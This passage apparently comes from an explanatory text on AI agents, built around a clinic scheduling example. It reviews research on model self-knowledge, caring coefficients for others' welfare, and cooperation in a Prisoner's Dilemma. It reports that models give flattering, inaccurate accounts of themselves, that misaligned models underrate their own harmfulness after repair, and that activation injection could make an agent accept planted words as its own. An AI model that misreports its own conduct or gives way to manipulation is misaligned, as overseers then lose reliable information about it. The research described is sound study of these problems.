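
| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| *Given a description of the situation* | |
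| The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| *Given the model's record in other situations* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| A different model, Claude Sonnet 4, about this model | 0.28 |
| *Given the exact test items* | |
| The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
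| *Without asking any model* | |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself did not clearly improve on the general question, since the gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance. Blandfort and Pawar also found that models' answers about themselves had a correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models.

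This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since a model would then have nothing distinctive to know about itself. On the knowledge test they nearly did, with only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation specific to one model. But models differed a great deal in when they broke the airline's policy. The average behaviour of other models did not predict when a given model would do so (correlation −0.09), and a model's own predictions from the exact items reached only 0.11. Those predictions were difficult because the model received only the start of what became a long conversation.

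The models may have a little self-knowledge. Predictions from the exact items added some information beyond the average behaviour of other models, with a correlation of 0.12 after allowing for that average. Blandfort and Pawar note that a model could do this by reading the items well, without knowing anything about itself. The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

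**A flattering bias.** Asking models about themselves changed their predictions in one consistent way, by making them more flattering. In the evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they were given the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On the knowledge test, where a high score is good, naming the model raised its predictions. If the clinic's agent says that it rarely gives way to pressure, the clinic should treat this as a guess about AI agents in general, skewed in the agent's favour.

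**Training on one's own record.** A developer could try to fix this by training a model on examples of its own past behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar did this with four models, which became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training. However, a model's habits and its descriptions of them depend on the same network weights, so training that changes the descriptions can also change the habits. A measure of how readily a model agrees shifted by 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B and by 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B, so Llama's descriptions of itself after training were partly out of date.

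A developer can measure the new behaviour and train the agent again, but the retraining may change the behaviour again. The gains also did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. Training the clinic's agent to report how often it gives way to pushy assistants might therefore not improve its reports of how it treats older patients.

### Predicting an answer and describing a habit

Other experiments have given more positive results. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models about answers they had not yet given. For example, a model had to name the second letter of the word it would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount", without writing out the completion first. If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

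Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then trained GPT-4o on similar examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, by 49.4% to 36.6%. The researchers took these results as evidence of introspection, meaning that a model can learn about itself from its internal states as well as from its training data.

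Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how its answers would change. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. So a model's self-predictions can at least partly keep up with changes in its behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model internally works out what it would answer and then extracts the property it was asked about.

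This ability is limited. The models could not predict features of longer answers, such as the name of a story's main character. They were also no better than another model at predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. The training did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves, which the agents sending patients to the walk-in centre would need to do.

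*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to this kind of test because two models that learned from different data may each find their own behaviour easier to predict, even if neither inspects its internal states. Training in both directions rules out one model simply being the better predictor, but it doesn't rule out this effect of different training data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) similarly compares Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using claims about how each model behaves. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that models can have special access to their own states for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but not reliably.

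Models can also describe some habits that researchers have trained into them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as choosing a flat for Macbeth. For each character, five random weights determined how much features such as ceiling height counted for or against an option. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. They couldn't guess the weights from common sense, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

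When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave weights that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights behind their actual choices. For the original models, without this training, the correlation was close to zero. Training the models to report the weights for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about 0.75.

A model can have preferences before it can describe them accurately. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and tested the largest one at different points in its training. At an early point, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

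Atkinson and colleagues also found that versions that described themselves accurately used more similar internal components for making a choice and describing a preference than less accurate versions did. An accurate description could therefore draw on the same stored preference that drives the choice. If this holds outside such simple settings, a developer might be able to check whether an agent's account of itself comes from the preferences that drive its choices, even where nobody can observe the behaviour.

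In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can judge how harmful they are. Training a model on wrong answers to trivia questions, or on insecure code, can make it harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 this way, then trained them on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. Across 15 versions, the models' ratings of their own harmfulness had a correlation of 0.79 with their measured harmfulness.

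The self-ratings were least reliable after the repair. For the models trained on trivia, average measured harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1, while their self-ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more successful than it was.

### Noticing a planted thought

A model's description of itself may also be accurate by luck, or because its training data included that description. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested for a more direct connection between models' internal states and their self-descriptions by altering their activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery.

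Lindsey recorded a model's activations while it read text in capital letters, then subtracted its activations for an ordinary prompt. The difference represents the concept of capitals. Lindsey added it to the model's activations during another conversation and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had affected its written output, so it could not have detected the injection by reading its own words.

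Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at a suitable strength and place in the network. Another experiment is more relevant to an agent that deals with others. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident, but if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional. An agent with this ability might notice that someone had inserted a promise to a patient into its transcript, but an attacker who could alter its activations might convince it that the promise was its own.

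Later work found that models may have more of this ability than they usually show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections, with no false alarms. When the researchers disabled an internal direction involved in refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that training models to deny having thoughts suppresses accurate reports. The ability seems to come from training on people's preferences between answers. Before that training, the model claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

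Researchers agree less about what the models are detecting. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) gave four open models prompts that pushed them towards a concept without changing their activations directly. The models often reported these prompts as injections, even when the instructions explained the difference. They may have noticed only that something was unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* adds that models use largely separate components to detect an injection and to name its content.

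Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a related task may be easier than it looks. They altered a model's activations at one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. The fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time in the most favourable set-up. But a simple external classifier, given the activations of an untrained network with random weights, was right 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. The alteration leaves a trace that a simple method can detect, so a model that reports it may have no wider access to its own workings.

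### Why both sets of results can hold

An injected concept is present in the network while the model answers the question about it, and the model may be able to work out a one-word completion in a single pass through the network. But how often it gives way to pushback is a pattern across many conversations, and the model may not represent that rate anywhere while it answers. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and one of their experiments fits it. When they gave Llama 3.3 70B training like Binder's, its accuracy on questions about single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19.

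The habits in Plunkett's experiment also governed many choices, and the models could describe them fairly well. But each habit consisted of five numbers that applied in the same way to every choice, and the training gave the models many clear examples. A tendency to give way, by contrast, depends on who is pushing, how hard and about what. According to Blandfort and Pawar, ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for keeping track of such tendencies.

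The GPT-4.1 results concern a different question, because Vaugrante and colleagues compared overall harmfulness between versions of a model, while Blandfort and Pawar compared situations within each model. A person can know that they have a bad temper without knowing what sets it off. It would help the clinic to know that its agent generally tends to give way, but to protect Ana it also needs to know whether the agent gives way to parties like Ben's assistant.

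### Keeping the record outside the model

A system can describe itself accurately without introspection if it can look up what it has done. Blandfort and Pawar suggest giving models access to a record of their own behaviour. Their results are also a reason to have someone else interpret the record, since Claude Sonnet 4 made better predictions from a model's record than the model itself did. If there is no record, they recommend using measurements of a similar model or asking what AI agents in general would do.

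The clinic could compare its agent's past triage with what doctors later found. If the triage was right for 160 of 200 patients, its measured accuracy is 80%, give or take about 6 percentage points. Even the top of that range is below the 89% at which asking Ana stops being worthwhile. With only 20 patients, the margin would be about 18 points either way, too wide to tell whether asking her is worthwhile.

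The clinic also has to follow up patients who did not get an appointment. Otherwise the record will leave out many of the urgent cases that the triage wrongly cleared, and the agent will look more accurate than it is.

The kind of mistakes the triage makes also matters. Suppose it is right 80% of the time overall but misses 40% of urgent cases. After it labels Ana's case routine, the chance that the case is urgent is 16%, and asking is worth 0.97. If, with the same overall accuracy, it misses only 5% of urgent cases and most of its mistakes are false alarms, the chance is 2.8% and asking is worth 0.17, less than the 0.3 needed to justify it. The agent's self-model should therefore include separate error rates for urgent and routine cases.

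## Giving other agents' welfare weight in a decision

The clinic's agent could have every fact about Ana, Ben and the nurse right and still be unable to decide whom to book. It estimates Ana's expected gain at 4.4 units, Ben's gain at 5 and the nurse's loss at 1, and so far it has given each person equal weight when adding these up. Equal weighting is a moral choice, so whoever designs or runs the agent should be able to defend it.

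*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) represents the weight given to another agent's welfare as a number called a caring coefficient. The coefficient multiplies that agent's expected welfare in the acting agent's objective. At 0, the acting agent ignores the other agent's welfare. The higher the coefficient, the more the acting agent will sacrifice for the other agent.

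### The objective

The acting agent learns by trial and error to get the highest total score. At every step before the last, it scores its own reward multiplied by a coefficient, α₁. At the last step, the score also depends on what the agent leaves behind for others:

*score* = α₁ × *r* + γ × α₂ × Σ P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′)

The kitchen robot that put the dishes back used the same formula, with the human's observations added. Here *r* is the agent's own reward (often −1 for each step), *s*′ is the state it leaves behind, and γ is the discount for later rewards. *V* is a value function, which gives the total reward somebody can expect from that state onwards. The agent may not know whose interests are at stake or what those interests are, so it considers several value functions, and P(*V*) is the probability it gives to each. The sum averages over these possible interests, and α₂ is the caring coefficient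 for others.

At the clinic, one value function could describe the case where Ana's illness is urgent and another the case where it is routine. Averaging the two functions gives the same totals as before, 4.4 for Ana and 4 for Ben.

The balance between the coefficients matters once the agent has a reward of its own, such as the 0.5-unit bonus for filling the slot quickly with Ben. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the agent picks Ben because the bonus exceeds the patients' 0.4 difference in favor of Ana. If α₂ alone is raised above 1.25, that difference outweighs the bonus and the agent picks Ana. A negative α₂ would make the agent seek out ways to harm people, a misuse that Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn about.

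### What consideration costs

The experiments take place in gridworlds, simulated floors of squares where agents move one step at a time. In four of them, the acting agent uses a kitchen before another agent does. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues compared an agent using their method with one that ignores others and one that imagines it will also be the next user. The table gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next user.

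| Situation | Ignores others | Imagines itself as next user | Considers the real next user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open fridge would ruin the food | 0, next user fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The next user has a peanut allergy | 0, next user fails | 1, next user fails | 2, 0 |
| The next user is short and needs the salt | 0, next user fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| The next user needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, saves 2 | 1, saves 2 |

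Being considerate took at most two extra steps, and in three of the four situations it determined whether the next user succeeded. The agent that imagined itself as the next user wiped up the peanuts but didn't disinfect the kitchen, because it had no allergy and considered only what someone just like itself would need.

An earlier version of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) shows larger sacrifices in a workshop where two agents share one key and each has to make a box. Both agents work at the same time, and the paper raises the first agent's coefficient for the second while keeping that agent's coefficient for itself at 1.

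| Coefficient for the second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest setting, the first agent walks out with the key and the second can't finish. Returning the key takes 1 unit from the first agent and saves the second 90, so a coefficient on the second agent's welfare just above 1/90 is enough for the first to return it. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent waits and lets the second use the key first, giving up 8 units so that the second can gain 8. The total stays the same.

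When the agents took turns instead, the first could also carry extra wood to the factory for the second, at a penalty of 12. At high coefficients it did, and the average reward of the two fell. This happened because an agent with a coefficient of 3 would give up nearly 3 units to bring someone else 1, whereas with equal coefficients it accepts a loss only if it brings others a larger gain.

That is a reason to keep the coefficients equal only if the acting agent's reward matters as much as other people's welfare. A robot's reward of −1 per step may not represent anything that anyone feels. If it doesn't, the robot's designer can reasonably set α₂ well above 1, and the limit on α₂ should come from whoever has to wait for the robot or pay for it.

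### Other ways of counting

The value functions can also be combined in ways other than averaging. In another gridworld, six agents enter from different points and each scores by playing with a doll. The first to arrive decides where to leave it. An agent that maximises the others' average prospects leaves the doll near most of them. One that considers only the lowest of the value functions leaves it where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. A third version counts only losses relative to each agent's prospects at the start, so it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make the sixth agent worse off.

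The objective can also give each agent a separate coefficient, or consider only the agent who would end up worst off. Here is what would happen at the clinic under each rule if nobody has the slot yet and the agent has no bonus.

| Rule | Slot to Ana | Slot to Ben | Slot left empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 1 | 4.4 | 4 | 0 |
| Patients at 1, nurse at 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Worst case | 2 | 4 | 0 |
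| No credit for benefits | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Worst-off person | 0 | −1 | 0 |

**Separate weights.** If the nurse's weight is *w*, Ben's option is worth 5 − *w*, so the agent chooses it once *w* falls below 0.6. Leaving the nurse off the list is the same as setting *w* to 0. The nurse's overtime pay belongs in the estimate of the nurse's loss, even though the clinic might want to lower the weight because of it. If the pay reduces the loss from 1 to 0.5 and the agent also cuts the weight from 1 to 0.5, the loss counts as only 0.25 because the agent has counted the pay twice.

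Giving one party's welfare a high weight can leave another party worse off. In another gridworld, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden, which upsets that agent by 20 units. If the acting agent gives the garden's owner a coefficient of 0, it walks straight across. With a coefficient of 1, it walks around the garden. With 10, it builds a fence, even though it loses 50 units by doing so, because it would count another trespass as a loss of 200. The third agent then has to take the long way around too.

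The worst-case rule gives the slot to Ben, because Ana could turn out to be a routine case and gain only 2. This is an odd result for a rule meant to prevent disasters, and it comes from measuring what treatment adds. If the agent instead measures what Ana loses by going untreated, which is 10 if her case is urgent and 2 if it is routine, then giving Ben the slot is worth −6 at worst and giving it to Ana is worth 0, so Ana gets it. The averages change too, but Ana's lead stays at 0.4. A designer who uses the worst-case rule therefore has to choose a zero point, a choice that doesn't affect decisions based on averages.

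**No credit for benefits.** A rule that counts harms to others but not benefits gives the agent no reason to fill the slot, because neither booking Ana nor leaving it empty harms anybody. The rule makes sense for a robot that has some other task and should avoid doing damage while performing it. At the clinic, helping patients is the task, so the reason to book anyone would have to come from the agent's own reward. The rule also favours whoever already has the slot. If the clinic had booked Ben and then heard from Ana, the agent would count Ben's loss of 5 and none of Ana's gain, even if her case were certainly urgent.

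If everyone starts at the same level, a rule that judges each option by its worst-off person ranks Ana above Ben, because appointing Ben would leave the nurse below the others. Reducing the nurse's weight doesn't change this, because the weighted loss is still below 0. The rule ranks appointing Ana and leaving the slot empty equally, because the worst-off person stays at 0 in both cases. Comparing the next worst-off person, and then the next, breaks the tie in Ana's favour.

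A designer can also give weight to what others are able to do, without estimating how much they would enjoy it. In an office gridworld, five agents may later need a key to collect a parcel, and not all of them can enter every room. When the coefficient on their abilities is 1, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest room, where two of them can get it. At 5, it walks to a room open to four of them, and at 25, to the common area, which all five can reach. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines harmful side effects by their effect on other agents' ability to act.

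All these results depend on simplifications. The others follow fixed habits, so none of them can exploit the acting agent's concern. In most of the experiments, the researchers also told the agent exactly what the others wanted. And because the agent is penalized for the others' losses only when it finishes, it may learn never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this won't happen if each step has a negative reward, there is no discounting and finishing is possible. A scheduling agent that loses nothing by waiting would have no such guarantee and might never close the day's bookings.

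### When people care about each other

The formula treats each person's welfare as a separate quantity, but people are often happier when someone they love is happy. Let *u* be a person's basic welfare, meaning how their life goes apart from their concern for others. Let *U* be their total satisfaction, which includes that concern. For two people who care about each other's total satisfaction:

*U*₁ = *u*₁ + *a* × *U*₂

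*U*₂ = *u*₂ + *b* × *U*₁

Each total contains the other, so the concern goes round in a loop. Putting the equation for *U*₂ into the one for *U*₁ gives *U*₁ = *u*₁ + *a* × *u*₂ + *ab* × *U*₁, and therefore:

*U*₁ = (*u*₁ + *a* × *u*₂) ÷ (1 − *ab*)

If both people have a basic value of 1 and each gives the other's total a weight of 0.5, each total is 1.5 ÷ 0.75 = 2. This total builds up in rounds, as 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + .... If the weight is 0.9, each total is 1.9 ÷ 0.19 = 10, although their lives are otherwise no better.

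Suppose each person's satisfaction equals 1 plus a weight times the other's satisfaction. If the weight is 1, the equations have no solution, because each person would have to be 1 unit more satisfied than the other. If the weight is 2, the formula gives −1 for both. Two people who care intensely about each other and whose lives are going well would then be miserable, and would become more satisfied if their lives got worse. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, take both examples from earlier work by David Pearce, who called such a case unstable. They also describe a couple in which each person's satisfaction is the square root of the other's. Either both are at 0 or both are at 1, and the equations don't determine which.

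Larger groups reach the limit at lower weights. If three people have the same basic value and each gives a weight of 0.5 to each of the other two's totals, each total has to equal the basic value plus itself, which is impossible unless the basic value is 0. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) analyses such groups with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A simple condition from that theory is that each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1.

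As a commenter in the forum discussion *Taking into account another's preferences* points out, the loop doesn't change a person's own choices when *ab* is below 1. Whatever maximises *U*₁ also maximises *u*₁ + *a* × *u*₂, because dividing by 1 − *ab* scales every option's value equally. A designer can therefore give an agent a coefficient for other people's basic welfare and leave out the loop.

It matters much more to an outsider who adds up everybody's satisfaction. Suppose Ben and his partner care about each other at 0.5, and Ana lives alone. Ben's 5 units raise his total satisfaction by 6.67 and his partner's by 3.33, so the appointment seems to be worth 10, or 9 after subtracting the nurse's loss. Ana's benefit gets no such increase because she lives alone, so the agent would give her the slot only if the chance that her case is urgent were above 0.875, compared with 0.25 when it counts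 basic welfare.

### Counting only basic welfare

Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, gives another reason not to count people's concern for each other when adding up benefits. Alice and Bob could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for a study, Bob would pay $100 for a lounge, and each would pay $50 for the other to have their room. With concern included, the benefits appear to total $300, more than the extra rent. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and is sorry about the other's loss, so both end up worse off.

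The $300 total includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but not her regret at his rent. If it included both, the flat would be worth taking only if the rent they split were less than $200, which is also the sum of their private benefits alone. The difference can be large in practice. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, where people would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves.

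The economist Hanemann objected that a value someone holds out of concern for others is as legitimate as any other value. The objection has some merit, since on an experience-based account of welfare, a parent who lies awake worrying about a sick child is worse off. Bergstrom also shows that summing only private benefits can be too strict a test. It could reject a plan in which someone gladly accepts a private loss to help a person they love, even though both of them prefer the plan.

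The published version of *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2006) states that the argument for private benefits also assumes people care about each other's welfare as the other person sees it. If Ben's partner cares about his health but not about whether he enjoys his life, the partner cares about his treatment but not about what he gives up for it. Bergstrom reports that for concern focused on safety, the economist Jones-Lee puts the right figure between the private benefits and the full total.

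On balance, the clinic's agent should count basic welfare. Otherwise it would favour people with many friends and have to count the pleasure of anyone who wanted Ben to suffer. It should still include the practical effects on people close to a patient. If Ben's partner would miss a day's work to look after him, that lowers the partner's own basic welfare. If the agent needs to ask, it can ask what the partner would personally lose.

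### Comparing one person's welfare with another's

In every sum so far, we have counted a unit for Ana as worth the same as a unit for Ben. If the agent has understated Ben's gain by a little over 8% relative to hers, his option is worth more than 4.4 and he should have had the slot. Many economists have doubted that such comparisons mean anything, since nobody can observe two people's minds directly and measure them against each other.

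Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make these comparisons constantly. Someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert thinks about which friend would enjoy it most. To compare people with different tastes, Harsanyi imagines a function that takes in a person's situation and everything about them that shapes their satisfactions, such as genes, upbringing and experience, and whose psychological laws would be the same for everyone. Nobody knows these laws well, so the estimates are often wrong, particularly across cultures, but being wrong doesn't make them meaningless.

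To use a sum, the agent has to compare people's gains and losses, such as whether Ben gains more than Ana, but not how well off they were to begin with. To use a worst-off rule, it has to compare their levels of welfare. Suppose Ana starts at 10, Ben at 6 and the nurse at 20. Giving Ana the slot leaves Ben lowest at 6, while giving it to Ben leaves Ana lowest at 10, so the rule now picks Ben. The agent has estimated gains and losses at the clinic, but it doesn't know how well off anyone is overall.

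Under the worst-off rule, a higher caring coefficient can hurt the agent it is meant to help. The 2021 version multiplies each agent's welfare by its coefficient before comparing them. If the designer doubles Ben's coefficient, his 6 counts as 12, so Ana ranks as worse off and gets the slot. The formula works as intended in the gridworlds, where rewards are mostly negative and a higher coefficient makes a loss count as larger.

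A designer might try to avoid comparing agents' welfare by scoring each agent's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1. At the clinic, this would give the nurse's evening as much weight as Ben's treatment. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest using the coefficients to correct for differences in scale, but concede that the right values may be hard to find.

Harsanyi also tried to prove that adding is the right way to combine people's welfare. Greaves sets out Harsanyi's aggregation theorem in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The theorem assumes that, for each person and for society as a whole, there is a ranking of risky options that obeys the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. It also assumes that one option is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for somebody. These assumptions imply that the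 overall ranking matches a sum of individual utilities.

Those utilities come from people's preferences among gambles. Suppose Ana thinks an appointment tomorrow is as good as a coin toss between one today and one next week. Tomorrow then lies halfway between the other two on her scale. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that this scale may not measure welfare. The benefit to Ana of an appointment tomorrow might be closer to next week's than to today's, and she might rate it as highly as the coin toss only because she dislikes gambling. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no exact numerical meaning before decision theory supplied one. If so, there is no true scale for Harsanyi's to differ from, and the dispute is only about what the word means.

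Greaves accepts another objection, which matters more for a designer. The theorem treats each person's scale separately, so it can't show that a unit on Ana's scale equals a unit on Ben's. At most, it shows that overall good is a weighted sum. This supports the form of the considerate agent's objective but doesn't determine the caring coefficients.

In another argument for equal weights, Harsanyi imagined an observer with an equal chance of being anyone affected. At the clinic, this observer would expect 4.4 ÷ 3 = 1.47 units if Ana gets the slot and 4 ÷ 3 = 1.33 if Ben does, and would choose Ana. John Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own position would instead give priority to the worst-off. Both approaches still require comparing being Ana with being the nurse. Adler (2011), in *Harsanyi 2.0*, finds gaps in Harsanyi's account of such comparisons and proposes repairs. Gandjour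 (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, argues that several newer models still can't be used to compare the strength of two people's preferences.

The clinic can manage without a complete theory. It could agree with its staff and patients on rough equivalents, such as how many late finishes are as bad as a day of untreated fever. It should then check how far these figures could shift before the decision changed. A margin of 8% is too small to rely on.

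### Rights, consent and fair chances

Some critics reject the weighted sum even if the comparisons are perfect. Suppose that by staying an hour late the nurse could answer messages from 200 patients, each of whom would gain 0.01 units. The patients would gain 2 units in total and the nurse would lose 1, so the sum is higher if the nurse is made to stay. The critics object that no patient has a complaint nearly as serious as the nurse's, and that the nurse never agreed to stay.

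Utilitarians reply that small losses still count. *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* holds that imposing a loss is justified only if it avoids a greater one, and that all losses count equally, whoever bears them and however hard they are to see. On this view, protecting the nurse and ignoring the patients only favours the person whose loss is easier to notice. A worst-off rule would protect the nurse, but it can go too far. If everyone starts from the same level, it would refuse Ben a treatment worth 1,000 units to spare the nurse a loss of 1.

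Giving the nurse's welfare a higher weight doesn't fully answer the objection, because enough benefit to others can outweigh any finite weight. Consent also seems to be a different kind of reason from welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mother who thinks some advice would do her adult son good but keeps it to herself because the matter is his business. Her moral reason for holding back doesn't depend on making him better off, so a sum of welfare leaves it out unless the designer adds it.

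An AI system can rule out certain options before adding up everyone's welfare. The clinic's agent could drop any plan that keeps a nurse late without the nurse's permission, then choose the best of the rest. This would protect the nurse however many patients wanted a reply. It would also stop the agent from keeping the nurse late to help someone in a life-threatening emergency if it couldn't reach the nurse in time to ask. The clinic could allow exceptions when the welfare at stake exceeds some threshold, but it would have trouble justifying a threshold of 50 units rather than 40.

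Often the agent can avoid the conflict by asking the person who would lose out what would make up for the loss. Economists who defend a policy because its gains exceed its losses have long had to explain why the losers should accept it. John Hicks, whom Bergstrom quotes, wrote that without compensation "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims". Suppose the nurse would stay in return for a free morning, which makes up for the nurse's whole loss and leaves the clinic 0.5 units worse off. Giving Ben the slot is then worth 4.5, slightly more than giving it to Ana, and the nurse has agreed to it.

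A weighted sum also leaves out fair chances. If Ana and Ben stood to gain exactly the same, with no loss to the nurse, the sum would rate choosing either of them the same as tossing a coin. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that the coin is better, because it gives both a chance. Most people in the kidney experiment seem to have agreed, since they usually chose the coin when they could. A defender of the sum can reply that a toss matters because it prevents favouritism and leaves the loser less resentful, which are effects on welfare that the agent can count. That reply doesn't cover a loser who never learns how the clinic decided but may still have a complaint about not getting a chance.

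Ethicists have proved that some sets of plausible principles can't all hold at once. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley treats this as a reason not to give an AI system a single utility function. The clinic's agent still has to decide what to do with the slot. It could calculate the result under several rules and act alone only when they agree. When they disagree, as they do about Ana and Ben, it could show a member of staff which weights the decision depends on and let that person choose.

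## Concern for agents that respond: cooperation and exploitation

Unlike the other agents in the gridworlds, people and AI systems change their behaviour according to how others treat them. Ben's assistant has a reason to report large losses if it notices that the scheduling agent gives way whenever somebody reports one.

Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent also deals every day with a neighbouring clinic's booking system. Both clinics get late cancellations, and a slot that is hard to fill at one often suits a patient waiting at the other. Each system can share its openings or keep them for its own patients. The table shows the daily gain for each clinic's patients, with the scheduling agent's clinic first.

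| | Neighbour shares | Neighbour keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares | 3 and 3 | 0 and 5 |
| Agent keeps | 5 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Whatever the neighbour does, the clinic's own patients gain more if the agent keeps its slots. The neighbour is in the same position, so if both systems look after only their own patients, they get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by sharing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which sharing is cooperation and keeping is defection.

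### Predicting a partner and caring about it

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, simulated pairs of agents playing this game for 100 rounds with the same payoffs. "Active inference" is a mathematical framework from neuroscience, but the agents' decision rule is simple enough to state without it:

*score* = (1 − λ) × *own expected payoff* + λ × *partner's expected payoff*

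At λ = 0 the agent counts only its own payoff, and at 0.5 it counts both payoffs equally, like the considerate agent with equal caring coefficients. A separate part of the program uses past rounds to estimate *p*, the probability that the partner will cooperate in the next round.

If the agent cooperates, its own expected payoff is 3*p*. If it defects, it expects 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p*, so cooperating sacrifices 1 + *p*. The partner expects 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p* if the agent cooperates and 1 − *p* if it defects, a difference of 4 − *p*. Cooperating therefore scores higher when λ(4 − *p*) is greater than (1 − λ)(1 + *p*), which simplifies to:

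λ > (1 + *p*) ÷ 5

An agent needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner that is sure to cooperate, but 0.2 is enough with a sure defector. The threshold is lower with a defector because cooperating gives up only 1 unit and brings the partner 4, while cooperating with a cooperator gives up 2 and brings the partner 3. An agent with λ at 0.3 would therefore share its slots with a neighbour it expected to keep everything but not with one it expected to share, while an agent with λ above 0.4 would share with either.

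*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) derives a threshold for cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let T be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The weight on the partner's payoff, relative to one's own, must exceed (T − R + P − S) ÷ (T + R − P − S). With the payoffs above, this relative weight is 3/7, which corresponds to λ = 0.3. The one-round rule gives the same threshold when the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

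In the simulations, agents sometimes chose the lower-scoring move at random, so cooperation rose gradually with λ. The table shows how often both agents cooperated when they had the same λ.

| λ of both agents | Without learning the partner's habits | With learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| 0.4 | 28.5% | 53.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
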